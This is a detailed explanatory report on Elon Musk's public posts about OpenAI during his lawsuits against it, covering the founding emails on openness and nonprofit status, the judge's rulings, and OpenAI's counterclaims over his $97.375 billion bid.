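# Elon Musk's Public Campaign on X During His Lawsuits Against OpenAI

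## What did Musk say about OpenAI in public while he was suing it?

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It started as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to make artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefit all humanity. Musk co-chaired the board and gave about $38 million, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). He left in February 2018 after his co-founders refused him control, according to OpenAI's counterclaims against him (OpenAI, 2025). In 2022 he took over Twitter, now X, where he has more than 200 million followers. In March 2023 he set up a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and acquired X two years later.

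Musk has sued OpenAI twice over its mission. Irell & Manella filed the first suit in California Superior Court on 29 February 2024, and Musk withdrew it on 11 June. Marc Toberoff, a Malibu copyright lawyer and film producer who had no part in filing the first suit, filed the second in federal court in August 2024. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Steven Molo of MoloLamken made the opening statement for Musk, as Courthouse News reported in *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. Toberoff stayed on the team and questioned at least one witness.

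OpenAI alleges that Musk's public statements during the lawsuits were part of a "carefully coordinated media campaign" meant to bring it down. Musk accuses OpenAI of betraying the charitable mission he helped fund. In this report, "campaign" means only the statements themselves.

### Slogans about the company

Musk began posting about the state suit as soon as his lawyers filed it. He told his followers that "OpenAI is a house of cards," and OpenAI quoted the line a year later in its counterclaims.

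OpenAI first responded privately, in a memo to staff. It said that it "categorically disagrees" with the suit and suggested that Musk had regrets, as Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it*. On 5 March 2024 it published a blog post that reproduced old emails between Musk and the other founders. In the post, OpenAI complained that Musk had sued "when we started making meaningful progress", which Metz and Ghaffary (2024) quoted in *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit*. On X, OpenAI linked to the post and said it would ask the court to dismiss every claim.

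Musk replied underneath in two parts. The first, "Change your name", is time-stamped 1:27 a.m., 6 March 2024, in a screenshot on Know Your Meme. The second was "To ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Move to Dismiss Elon Musk’s Lawsuit*. NDTV quoted the two as a single sentence. It also reported another post, "OpenAI needs to stop living a lie", and Musk's doctored version of a photograph of Altman, in which his OpenAI guest badge read "ClosedAI". Altman had posted the original, which was taken during the few days in November 2023 when he was out of his job as chief executive.

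The name sums up an argument Musk had made before he sued. In a February 2023 tweet that Fortune (2023) reproduced, he wrote that he had chosen the word "Open" because OpenAI was meant to be open source, with its code published for anyone to use. It was also meant to be a nonprofit and a counterweight to Google. Instead, he wrote, it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". So "closed" covers two complaints, one about secrecy and one about who profits from the company. In the state suit, according to OpenAI's summary, Musk similarly claimed that a "Founding Agreement" obliged the company to open-source its latest technology and not to license it to Microsoft.

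The post makes little sense as a settlement offer, because a new name would not have opened the code or changed the Microsoft licence. It works better as a taunt that OpenAI could keep its secrets but should stop claiming to be open. OpenAI disputes Musk's account of what "open" meant, and it kept its name. The offer concerned the state suit, which Musk dropped three months later anyway. Nothing connects the offer to the federal suit that went to trial.

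Four other phrases appear in OpenAI's counterclaims without dates or context: "digital Frankenstein's monster", "a lie", "evil" and "a total scam". OpenAI called them part of a "barrage of invective" on X. Its lawyers listed them after the start of the federal suit in August 2024 in their narrative and filed the document on 9 April 2025, so the posts probably fall between those dates, though "a lie" could equally come from the March 2024 post about "living a lie". OpenAI, Musk's opponent in the case, chose these fragments, and most are too short to show what he was objecting to. The Frankenstein phrase is more informative because it presents OpenAI as a creation that escaped its maker, which is much the same story Musk tells in his lawsuits.

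Musk also criticised OpenAI's deals and its main product. When Apple announced in mid-2024 that it would build ChatGPT into its devices, he called it "patently absurd" that Apple could not make its own AI yet would somehow ensure that OpenAI protected users' privacy. He threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, and Musk questioned on X whether the money existed. Altman replied that Musk was "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time", but that what is good for the country is not always best for Musk's companies. Altman told his staff to ignore Musk's comments, according to a Washington Post report that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) cited in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk is not a happy person*.

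A year later, in January 2026, Musk attacked ChatGPT's safety. He reposted a claim that the chatbot had links to nine deaths and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." The claim came from an influencer account, DogeDesigner, which gave no source for the number, and according to Gizbot, Forbes could not verify it. Altman disputed Musk's framing within hours. Musk sells a competing chatbot, so such a warning helps his business whether or not it is sound. The same is true of his Apple and Stargate posts, which is one reason his motives are hard to infer from his words.

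### Personal attacks on Altman

Musk's nicknames came later than his slogans. In October 2024 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, "I don't trust OpenAI. I don't trust Sam Altman," and added that nobody untrustworthy should control the world's most powerful AI. By 3 December he was calling Altman "Swindly Sam", in the style of Donald Trump's names for his opponents, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk is ratcheting up his attacks on his old partner*. That report gives the earliest firm date for the nickname, though Musk may have used it somewhat earlier.

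Altman said that month that he stayed out of such exchanges. In an interview with the Free Press, he called Musk a bully and said of OpenAI, "We do not sit there and throw tomatoes back and forth on Twitter." He did not see the attacks as particular to him, saying Musk had earlier targeted Bezos, Gates and Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's account of the interview (2024).

The restraint lasted about seven weeks. On 10 February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Altman declined on X and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the price, mocking how much value the platform had lost under Musk. Musk replied by calling him a "swindler". He also posted "Scam Altman" with a video of Altman at a US committee hearing, according to City AM's *Musk brands Altman a ‘swindler’ after OpenAI rejects $100bn bid*. The next day a Bloomberg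 interviewer asked Altman whether the bid came from insecurity about xAI. "Probably his whole life is from a position of insecurity," Altman answered, adding that he felt for Musk. He told CNBC that the bid was an attempt to "slow down a competitor" (Fortune, 2025).

Musk posted the two words "Scam Altman" on 10 February 2025, the earliest dated use found of the nickname. LatestLY embedded the post. When the trial opened in April 2026, at least fourteen months after Musk began using the name, Roytburg described it as his new nickname for his old friend. Musk had also used it on 19 June 2025, just after the release of *The OpenAI Files*, a report critical of the company's governance and safety practices. That post appears in The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk reignites feud with Sam Altman after OpenAI controversy surfaces*. The nickname accuses Altman of fraud, an accusation Musk also made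 at length in the federal suit, where he had to prove it.

In August 2025 Musk and Altman fought over app rankings. Musk accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in its App Store, called this an "unequivocal antitrust violation" and threatened to sue. Apple replied that its store is "fair and free of bias". Nolan reported that X users, and Grok too, pointed out that the AI apps DeepSeek and Perplexity had previously topped the rankings. Altman responded on 12 August by alleging that Musk manipulates X to help himself and his companies and to harm competitors and people he dislikes. He linked to a 2023 report by the newsletter Platformer that Musk had told engineers to boost his own posts. Musk has denied that report.

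Musk wrote to Altman, "You got 3M views on your bullshit post, you liar," and complained that many of his own posts drew fewer views although he had 50 times as many followers. Altman answered, "Skill issue." Entrepreneur's *‘Will You Sign an Affidavit?’* quotes the exchange. Musk's point has some force, since a critic whom X was suppressing would be unlikely to reach three million views, but one post's view count cannot show how X treats competitors in general. On 25 August, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. That antitrust case is separate from the federal suit over OpenAI's mission, and different law firms brought it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Elon Musk Taps Two Boutique Law Firms for Apple, OpenAI Battle* (2025).

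Musk's most serious post in these years was about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of violating copyright. Balaji died in his San Francisco apartment in November 2024. The police and the medical examiner found that he had shot himself and ruled out foul play. The gun was his own, the entrances were locked from the inside, and investigators found no sign of another person. His parents reject the finding and allege signs of a struggle and lapses in the investigation. On 10 September 2025, Tucker Carlson pressed Altman about the case on air. Altman said that "it looks like a suicide to me" and remarked that he had not given many interviews in which someone accused him of murder. Hours later, Musk responded to coverage of the interview by writing "He was murdered," without naming a killer or offering evidence. *Elon Musk escalates feud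 with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025) contrasts the post with the official record.

Altman started the next exchange in the autumn of 2025, when he posted screenshots of his attempt to cancel a Tesla Roadster order after waiting seven and a half years. He called them "a tale in three acts". Musk replied that Altman had left out a fourth act, in which Tesla refunded him within 24 hours, and added, "But that is in your nature." In another post, he wrote, "You stole a non-profit." IANS's *You forgot to mention act 4* quotes both posts. Musk posted the second on 1 November, four days after OpenAI had announced a restructuring that left its nonprofit in control of the for-profit business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk, Altman Reignite Feud as OpenAI Reshapes Under New Foundation* quotes Altman's reply that he had helped turn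 "the thing you left for dead" into what should become "the largest non-profit ever", and that Musk knew as well as anyone that this required a structure like the new one. Altman also asked, "Can't we just move on now?", according to Asianet Newsable.

### Commentary on the case

Most of the quotable lines about the litigation itself came from Toberoff. Musk gave no reason when he withdrew the state suit, one day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. Two explanations appeared later. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk dropped the case after a friendly chat with Altman around a firepit at a conference in Montana. *The Overlord's Underdog* (Dotan, 2026), a profile of Toberoff, reports that he told Musk's team by phone, from his yoga mat at six in the morning, to "Pull it now!" Toberoff wanted to bring a bigger case and feared that a loss at the hearing would damage it.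 Both accounts could be true, but Toberoff's better explains the timing and the new suit eight weeks later.

When he launched that suit, he joked to Reuters that the "prior case was a Goldfish" and this one was "a Great White", a remark PYMNTS carried. He told the New York Times that the earlier suit had "lacked teeth". Windows Central quoted a written statement in which he promised to burst the defendants' "hot-air philanthropy". OpenAI declined to comment on the new suit and pointed reporters to the emails it had already published. It later objected that the new suit rested on the same story as the earlier one, although Toberoff had added claims of fraud and racketeering.

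Toberoff wrote his court papers in the same style. In the complaint of August 2024 he wrote of "perfidy and deceit" of "Shakespearean proportions", and in an expanded version later that year he called OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon". When the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, he said that they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). After Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, a CNBC presenter read out his victory statement, which borrowed a line about false faces and false hearts from *Macbeth*. Toberoff sent Dotan the clip and commented that it was "Saturday Night Live".

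OpenAI's lawyers were just as harsh. In their first court response to the state suit, in March 2024, they called the Founding Agreement "a fiction" that Musk had "conjured to lay unearned claim" to the success of a venture he had abandoned, as Fortune (2024) reported. On X, the investor Vinod Khosla described the suit as a way to soothe "a bruised ego". Two years later William Savitt, OpenAI's lead counsel, told Dotan that the federal suit was "noise without substance" and part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment".

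The last dispute before the trial was over what Musk wanted from it. In January his side estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained up to $134 billion. By the eve of the trial he was asking the court to award any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. In a filing on 10 April 2026, OpenAI called this late change a "legal ambush" and accused him of "trying to recast his public narrative about his lawsuit", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). The new request fits the public role of a donor defending a charity better than a claim for his own benefit would, which is equally consistent with OpenAI's suspicion and with Musk having meant what he said all along.

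Pretrial disclosure also revealed a private exchange from February 2023, a year before the first suit. Altman called Musk "my hero" and told him that it hurt when he attacked OpenAI in public. Musk apologised and said he had not meant to be hurtful, "but the fate of civilization is at stake."

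## Do the founding records support what Musk says OpenAI was for?

Musk tweeted in February 2023 that OpenAI was created to be open source, a nonprofit and a counterweight to Google. On CNBC that May, he compared it to a group that sets out to save the Amazon rainforest and becomes a lumber company. He also claims that Altman and Brockman took the charity to enrich themselves, as in his November 2025 post to Altman, "You stole a non-profit". Both men deny this.

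The records support what Musk says about Google, but only partly support what he says about openness. On the nonprofit, some records support him and others don't. No court has decided whether anyone stole anything. Most of the evidence is emails and private notes that one side or the other selected for the lawsuits. Both sides trimmed their quotations in ways that matter, so it is useful to check them against the full texts in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

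### A counterweight to Google

Altman proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

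OpenAI agrees with Musk that it was founded to compete with Google. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, the founders' dinner in July 2015 centred on whether a new project could compete with Google's DeepMind. This is the best documented of Musk's claims, but it does little to support his lawsuit, because a rival to Google doesn't have to be a charity or publish its code. The wish to keep up with Google also later pushed the founders, including Musk, towards raising money from investors.

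### Open source

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. In the certificate, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is a real commitment but a weak one, because "seek" and "when applicable" give the directors wide discretion.

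The founders discussed limits on what OpenAI would release from the start. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source, and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to other parts of that plan but not to the bylaw.

The exchange that OpenAI quotes most often dates from 2 January 2016. A correspondent whose name is redacted had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and Musk forwarded the warning to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that "open" meant everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

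In its March blog post, OpenAI (2024) cited this exchange as proof that Musk never thought the mission required open-sourcing its most advanced AI. The post cut off the end of Sutskever's sentence, in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term". The missing words support Musk's account only slightly, because Sutskever's stated reason for sharing was recruitment. The evidence against that account also goes beyond Musk's one-word reply. In March 2016, Brockman sent Musk draft answers for a Wired fact-checker, including a warning that OpenAI might one day hold back dangerous technology, and Musk replied, "Sounds good."

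These emails make it hard to believe that OpenAI promised to publish everything. But they are a poor defence of what it later did, because Sutskever and Brockman both justified secrecy as a safety measure. Neither wrote anything to Musk about keeping the technology closed in order to sell it, which is what he accuses OpenAI of doing. In April 2020 the company also rewrote its certificate, replacing a promise to open-source technology with a promise to "distribute" it. Someone at OpenAI apparently thought the old wording no longer described the company. OpenAI (2025) includes both versions in an October motion asking the judge to rule without a trial.

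### A nonprofit

Three weeks before the launch, Altman outlined a Delaware nonprofit whose researchers would also receive stock in Y Combinator, the startup accelerator where he worked. Musk called the structure less than optimal. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote, referring to an ordinary company with shareholders. OpenAI presents this as evidence that he doubted the nonprofit from the beginning. He did have doubts, but the concern he stated was that combining a charity's salary with outside stock would muddle people's incentives, and he soon accepted the nonprofit. On 8 December he sent Altman a draft opening for the launch announcement, which described a "non-profit" with no obligation to make money.

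Gonzalez Rogers (2025) later dismissed Musk's false advertising claim in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, partly because, in that draft, he had helped write the statements in question.

By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that progress depended on computing power, and Sutskever estimated that the hardware for artificial general intelligence might cost up to $10 billion. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, about a meeting with Musk. According to Brockman, Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". OpenAI attributes those words to Musk in its counterclaims, but they come from Brockman's summary. Musk's own email of 11 August is firmer evidence of his view. OpenAI's software had just beaten top players at the video game Dota 2, and he wrote that it was "time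 to make the next step".

The next step was a for-profit company, and the talks about it mostly concerned how large a share and how much control Musk would have. On 28 August, Zilis sent him a list of the co-founders' open questions, including how to split the equity. On the same day, California's charity registry received the form in which OpenAI described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form lists Musk as a director.

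OpenAI (2024), in a December blog post, published much of the negotiation:

- Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 per cent.
- Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The counterclaims quote the first half of that sentence and leave out the second. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.
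- On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

OpenAI also alleges that Musk said he needed the equity to raise $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI is the only source for that remark.

The talks collapsed on 20 September. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over the technology, and that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". Musk replied within ten minutes, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

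OpenAI reads the September 2017 email as Musk leaving because he could not be in charge, while Musk treats it as setting a condition that Altman accepted. The email is the clearest written link between his money and the nonprofit form, but it came late. According to OpenAI's October 2025 motion, his promised quarterly payments of $5 million stopped in 2017, and from then until September 2020 he contributed mainly towards the rent. A condition he first spelled out in that email can hardly have applied to the millions he had already given, unless the earlier emails implied it.

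Musk did not stick to the nonprofit structure afterwards either. In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and saw two ways out, which were to expand OpenAI greatly with donations or to do the same with AI work at Tesla. A few days later he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called it "exactly right". Folding a charity into Tesla, a listed company that answers to shareholders, would have been a bigger departure from the founding structure than anything OpenAI had done by then.

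Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns, sent any excess to the nonprofit and remained under the nonprofit's control. Altman showed Musk the announcement beforehand, and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI alleges that Musk declined an offer of equity and raised no objection.

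Musk replies that he accepted a limited for-profit arm that served the charity, but not one that became "the main thing". This is his best answer, and it fits his remark about a "parallel nonprofit". It also explains how he could leave the 2019 company unchallenged, since Microsoft had not yet invested its first $1 billion. His own plan from 2017 is harder to explain, because it made the for-profit the main thing. In notes of a call that September, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit" to a company that is "essentially philanthropic". He agrees that the new company should carry the OpenAI name, and he wants the nonprofit to survive "in some form". His lawyers quoted the philanthropic part but left out the transition.

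In *OpenAI #16*, the outside commentator thezvi finds Altman less than candid on other matters but judges his account of the split more accurate than Musk's.

### The donations and the pledge

Nobody disputes that Musk's money mattered. By the time of the trial the usual figure was $38 million, but earlier figures were higher. In March 2025 the judge referred to undisputed donations of more than $44 million, and a year before that OpenAI had said he gave less than $45 million. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complains that he had not expected to supply 70 per cent of the cash. His share fell as others gave more. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, so he provided between 29 and 34 per cent of the total.

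OpenAI compares these sums with the $1 billion pledge in Musk's email of 22 November 2015. In that email, he rejected Brockman's figure of $100 million as too small to impress anyone, proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion, and wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." Strictly, he promised only to cover a shortfall, with no timetable, and the announcement presented the billion as a joint commitment by several donors. But the others gave only about $90 million, so the shortfall was nearly the whole amount, and Musk paid less than a twentieth of it. In the September 2017 email, he said he stopped because he thought his co-founders were using a charity to build themselves a company.

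### The charge of theft

The most damaging evidence for that suspicion is Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained in the federal suit. In September 2017 Zilis had told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (benefit corporation). He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight, in which Musk would "correctly" say that they had not been honest with him. He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt".

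OpenAI replies that Musk had demanded a specific commitment: two more board seats for himself, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. On this account, Brockman was working out why they could not honestly accept, and they never did. The longer extracts make that plausible, since in them Brockman writes that he must not say something because it would be a lie. But OpenAI's explanation does not account for the assurances Musk had already received in September, and the same entry contains the line "the true answer is that we want him out". Musk also heard more than reassurance. In a January 2018 email, Brockman told him that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, but also that investors were much keener than donors and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

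On the separate question of enrichment, Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their September 2017 email that "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" had influenced their decisions. They gave this as the reason they had nearly accepted Musk's control, and said they would give up their equity to keep working with him. The email therefore shows that they were thinking about money during talks about a company that Musk meant to own most of.

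OpenAI's founding certificate is stricter about money than about openness. It dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and bars directors, officers and other private persons from profiting from its assets. The nonprofit still exists, and OpenAI says it controls the for-profit business and holds a stake worth about $130 billion. The California Attorney General (2025) required the two to have an identical mission as a condition of the restructuring. "Stole" is therefore wrong if it means the charity was left with nothing. Musk's stronger point is that work begun with donations now earns returns for investors, including Microsoft, which has a 27 per cent stake.

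### What the judge decided

In court, Musk needed to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for its intended purpose. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Toberoff answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", as Fortune (2025) reported.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (4 March 2025) denied Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial and called the existence of a trust a "toss-up". No gift document set out terms for his donations. The judge found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought his donations on the terms he claimed, but she weighed the emails against signs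 that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit. He also submitted some of his X posts from 2023 and 2024, which could show that he was angry but were weak evidence of what he and his co-founders had agreed years earlier.

She was closer to Musk's side on the consequences of a breach. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public, and that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business would do irreparable harm. She added that the February 2025 bid undermined Musk's own claim of such harm, and she offered him an early trial.

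In May 2025 the judge held that the emails did not amount to an express contract, but let the implied contract and fraud claims continue. Musk dropped the implied contract claim that October. OpenAI then argued that he could not enforce a trust because his money had reached it through Y Combinator and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors take a tax deduction and give up legal control of the money.

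On 15 January 2026 the judge rejected that argument and sent the case to a jury. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she called the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. On fraud, she pointed to the contrast between Zilis's September email and Brockman's November note. Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, but legally it meant only that a reasonable jury could find for either side. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported that the claims of fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust survived.

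In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk dropped the fraud claims, to which Brockman's journal was most relevant. The charitable trust claim reached the jury, but the verdict was based on whether he had sued in time, and the merits were never decided.

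## How did OpenAI turn the posts into a harassment claim, and how did the court rule?

OpenAI cites Musk's posts as evidence of a long hostile campaign, but its legal claims against him are based on his February 2025 bid for the nonprofit's assets. In August 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claims, but she did not decide whether the bid was a sham or whether the posts were harassment.

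OpenAI had already accused Musk of harassment in October 2024, when it asked the judge to dismiss the federal suit. A headline in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a page that tracks the case, summarized OpenAI's view of the suit as "A Harassing Biz Move". On 9 April 2025, three OpenAI companies, including the nonprofit, filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI. Counterclaims are claims that a defendant brings against the party suing it. Altman did not join them, although he was the target of many of Musk's insults.

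### Where the posts appear

OpenAI alleges that Musk could not tolerate its success without him and set out to bring it down to benefit xAI. Its account of the campaign starts in March 2023, almost a year before the state suit. That month Musk incorporated xAI without announcing it, and days later he backed a call for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A few weeks after that, his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI, saying Musk wanted to be sure Microsoft was not exploiting the company. According to OpenAI, when it tried to restrict how Musk could use the documents, the lawyer warned that it would "regret this conversation." Musk announced xAI in July.

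OpenAI refers to his posts in several places in the document, including these:

- On 21 November 2023, the day OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, Musk linked to a letter that supposedly came from disgruntled employees. It accused Altman and Brockman of a "disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". Musk commented, "These seem like concerns worth investigating." (paragraph 64)
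- After filing the state suit, he called OpenAI "a house of cards". (paragraph 66)
- He later used the four insults that include "digital Frankenstein's monster". (paragraph 70)
- He was "repeatedly disparaging" OpenAI on X, on "false and derogatory grounds", to an audience of hundreds of millions. (paragraph 112)

The November 2023 post is the only one of these that OpenAI describes in any detail. OpenAI says people widely recognised the letter as a hoax, but cites nothing to support that. Musk did not vouch for the letter, though his comment invited readers to take it seriously when OpenAI's leadership was in doubt. He posted the comment three months before he first sued, so it is better evidence of hostility than of a media campaign built around a lawsuit.

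In its counterclaims, OpenAI complains about Toberoff's jokes to reporters, including the "Great White" line, which it calls "another media blast". It does not quote "ClosedAI", "Swindly Sam" or "Scam Altman". It also alleges that Musk publicly cast doubt on Stargate, the data-centre venture, while privately urging investors to stay out of it. Such lobbying could harm a competitor more directly than an insult on X, but OpenAI does not name any investor whom Musk approached.

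OpenAI says one of Musk's statements is false: that it planned to "convert" from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit would survive and only its for-profit subsidiary would change form. OpenAI is right about the structure, but "convert" is a common shorthand. Gonzalez Rogers herself referred to "OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation" in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), so it would be hard to treat the word alone as a malicious falsehood.

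### The two claims

OpenAI calls the overall pattern harassment, but harassment is not one of its legal claims. It made two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting another party's business relationships. Both are based on the bid. OpenAI did not sue for defamation, so it did not ask the court to decide whether "a total scam" or any other insult was a false statement of fact.

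The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI argues that the bid was unfair because Musk meant it to weaken a competitor, which would go against the policy behind the antitrust laws even if it broke none of them. It argues that the bid was fraudulent because it led the public to believe that Musk wanted to buy the assets when his aim was to cause disruption. To show that it lost money, OpenAI cites the fees it paid advisers to assess the bid and the working time its employees spent on it.

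The interference claim concerns OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. California law requires the interfering act to be wrongful for some reason beyond the disruption itself. OpenAI relies on an alleged breach of the Unfair Competition Law, so if the unfair competition claim fails, the interference claim as OpenAI wrote it also loses its legal basis.

The posts matter mainly to the remedy OpenAI is seeking. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order restitution, which means giving back what one has taken, or an injunction, which is an order to stop. Damages, including punitive damages, are available only through the interference claim. OpenAI does not say that Musk received any of the money it spent on advisers, so an injunction would be more useful than restitution. But the bid was a single event, and the board had already rejected it, so to justify an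 injunction OpenAI had to show that Musk was likely to do something similar again.

OpenAI describes the bid as "only the latest episode in a years-long campaign of harassment". In paragraph 112, under the unfair competition claim, it lists the earlier episodes: the call for a pause, the demand for documents, the disparagement on X, and the lawsuit that Musk filed and then withdrew. In paragraph 127, it gives a similar list to justify an injunction under the interference claim, but leaves out the disparagement. The omission probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI introduces the second list with "among other things" and repeats all its earlier allegations by reference. Still, it suggests that the posts were not essential to the argument. OpenAI asks the court to forbid further unfair or fraudulent business practices and further interference with its business relationships, but it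 does not specifically ask for an order against posting.

### The February 2025 bid

The bid came while Musk was trying to stop OpenAI's restructuring. He had asked for an emergency injunction in November 2024, and the judge heard arguments on 4 February 2025. Six days later, before she had ruled, his litigation counsel sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders included xAI, Baron Capital, Valor Management and several other investment firms, along with investors not named in the letter.

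OpenAI says that Musk's counsel gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board. The newspaper put the story on its front page. Musk's counsel also announced that the group would match or exceed any higher offer. The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February.

OpenAI gives several reasons for calling the bid a sham. The strongest concern money and preparation. The letter contained no evidence that the group could finance the purchase. It based the price partly on OpenAI's financial "projections", which OpenAI says it had never published or shown to any of the named bidders. None of them had examined the business first. Nearly $100 billion is a great deal to offer with so little groundwork, although a serious bidder can settle some of these matters later.

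OpenAI's most direct evidence of motive is a CNBC interview with Ron Baron, one of the investors in the bid. According to OpenAI, Baron admitted that he had done little work on the bid and had committed only $5 million, about one part in 19,000 of the price. He also suggested that the aim was to obtain "discovery", meaning access to an opponent's evidence, and to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. If this summary is fair, Baron saw the bid as a way to get information. The interview does not establish what the other investors intended, and OpenAI only infers that Baron got the idea from Musk.

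OpenAI also alleges that the bid price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. The digits match only after rounding $97.375 billion to $97.4 billion, and OpenAI's source is a newspaper opinion column. OpenAI quotes commentators who called the bid a "spoiler" or a "wrecking ball," but outsiders' opinions are little evidence of what Musk intended. The close ties between Musk and his fellow bidders are also weak evidence, since people often invest with someone who has made them money before.

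Toberoff replied that the bid was serious. The promise to beat other offers fits that, although OpenAI interprets the promise as a threat to keep its future uncertain. On 13 February, according to an Axios headline that OpenAI cites, Musk's lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. So the bid was at least partly a bargaining tool, but Musk could still have intended to pay if OpenAI accepted. Whether the bid was a sham depends mainly on whether the group could and would have paid, and no court has decided that.

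The harm is also disputed. Under the restructuring plan, the nonprofit would exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for shares in the new for-profit business, so someone might have to value that interest. OpenAI says Musk artificially raised the minimum price and confused the process. It says the bid also made investor relations more expensive during a fundraising round and might eventually raise its cost of capital. It adds that employees who remembered the mass layoffs at Twitter had reason to fear working for him.

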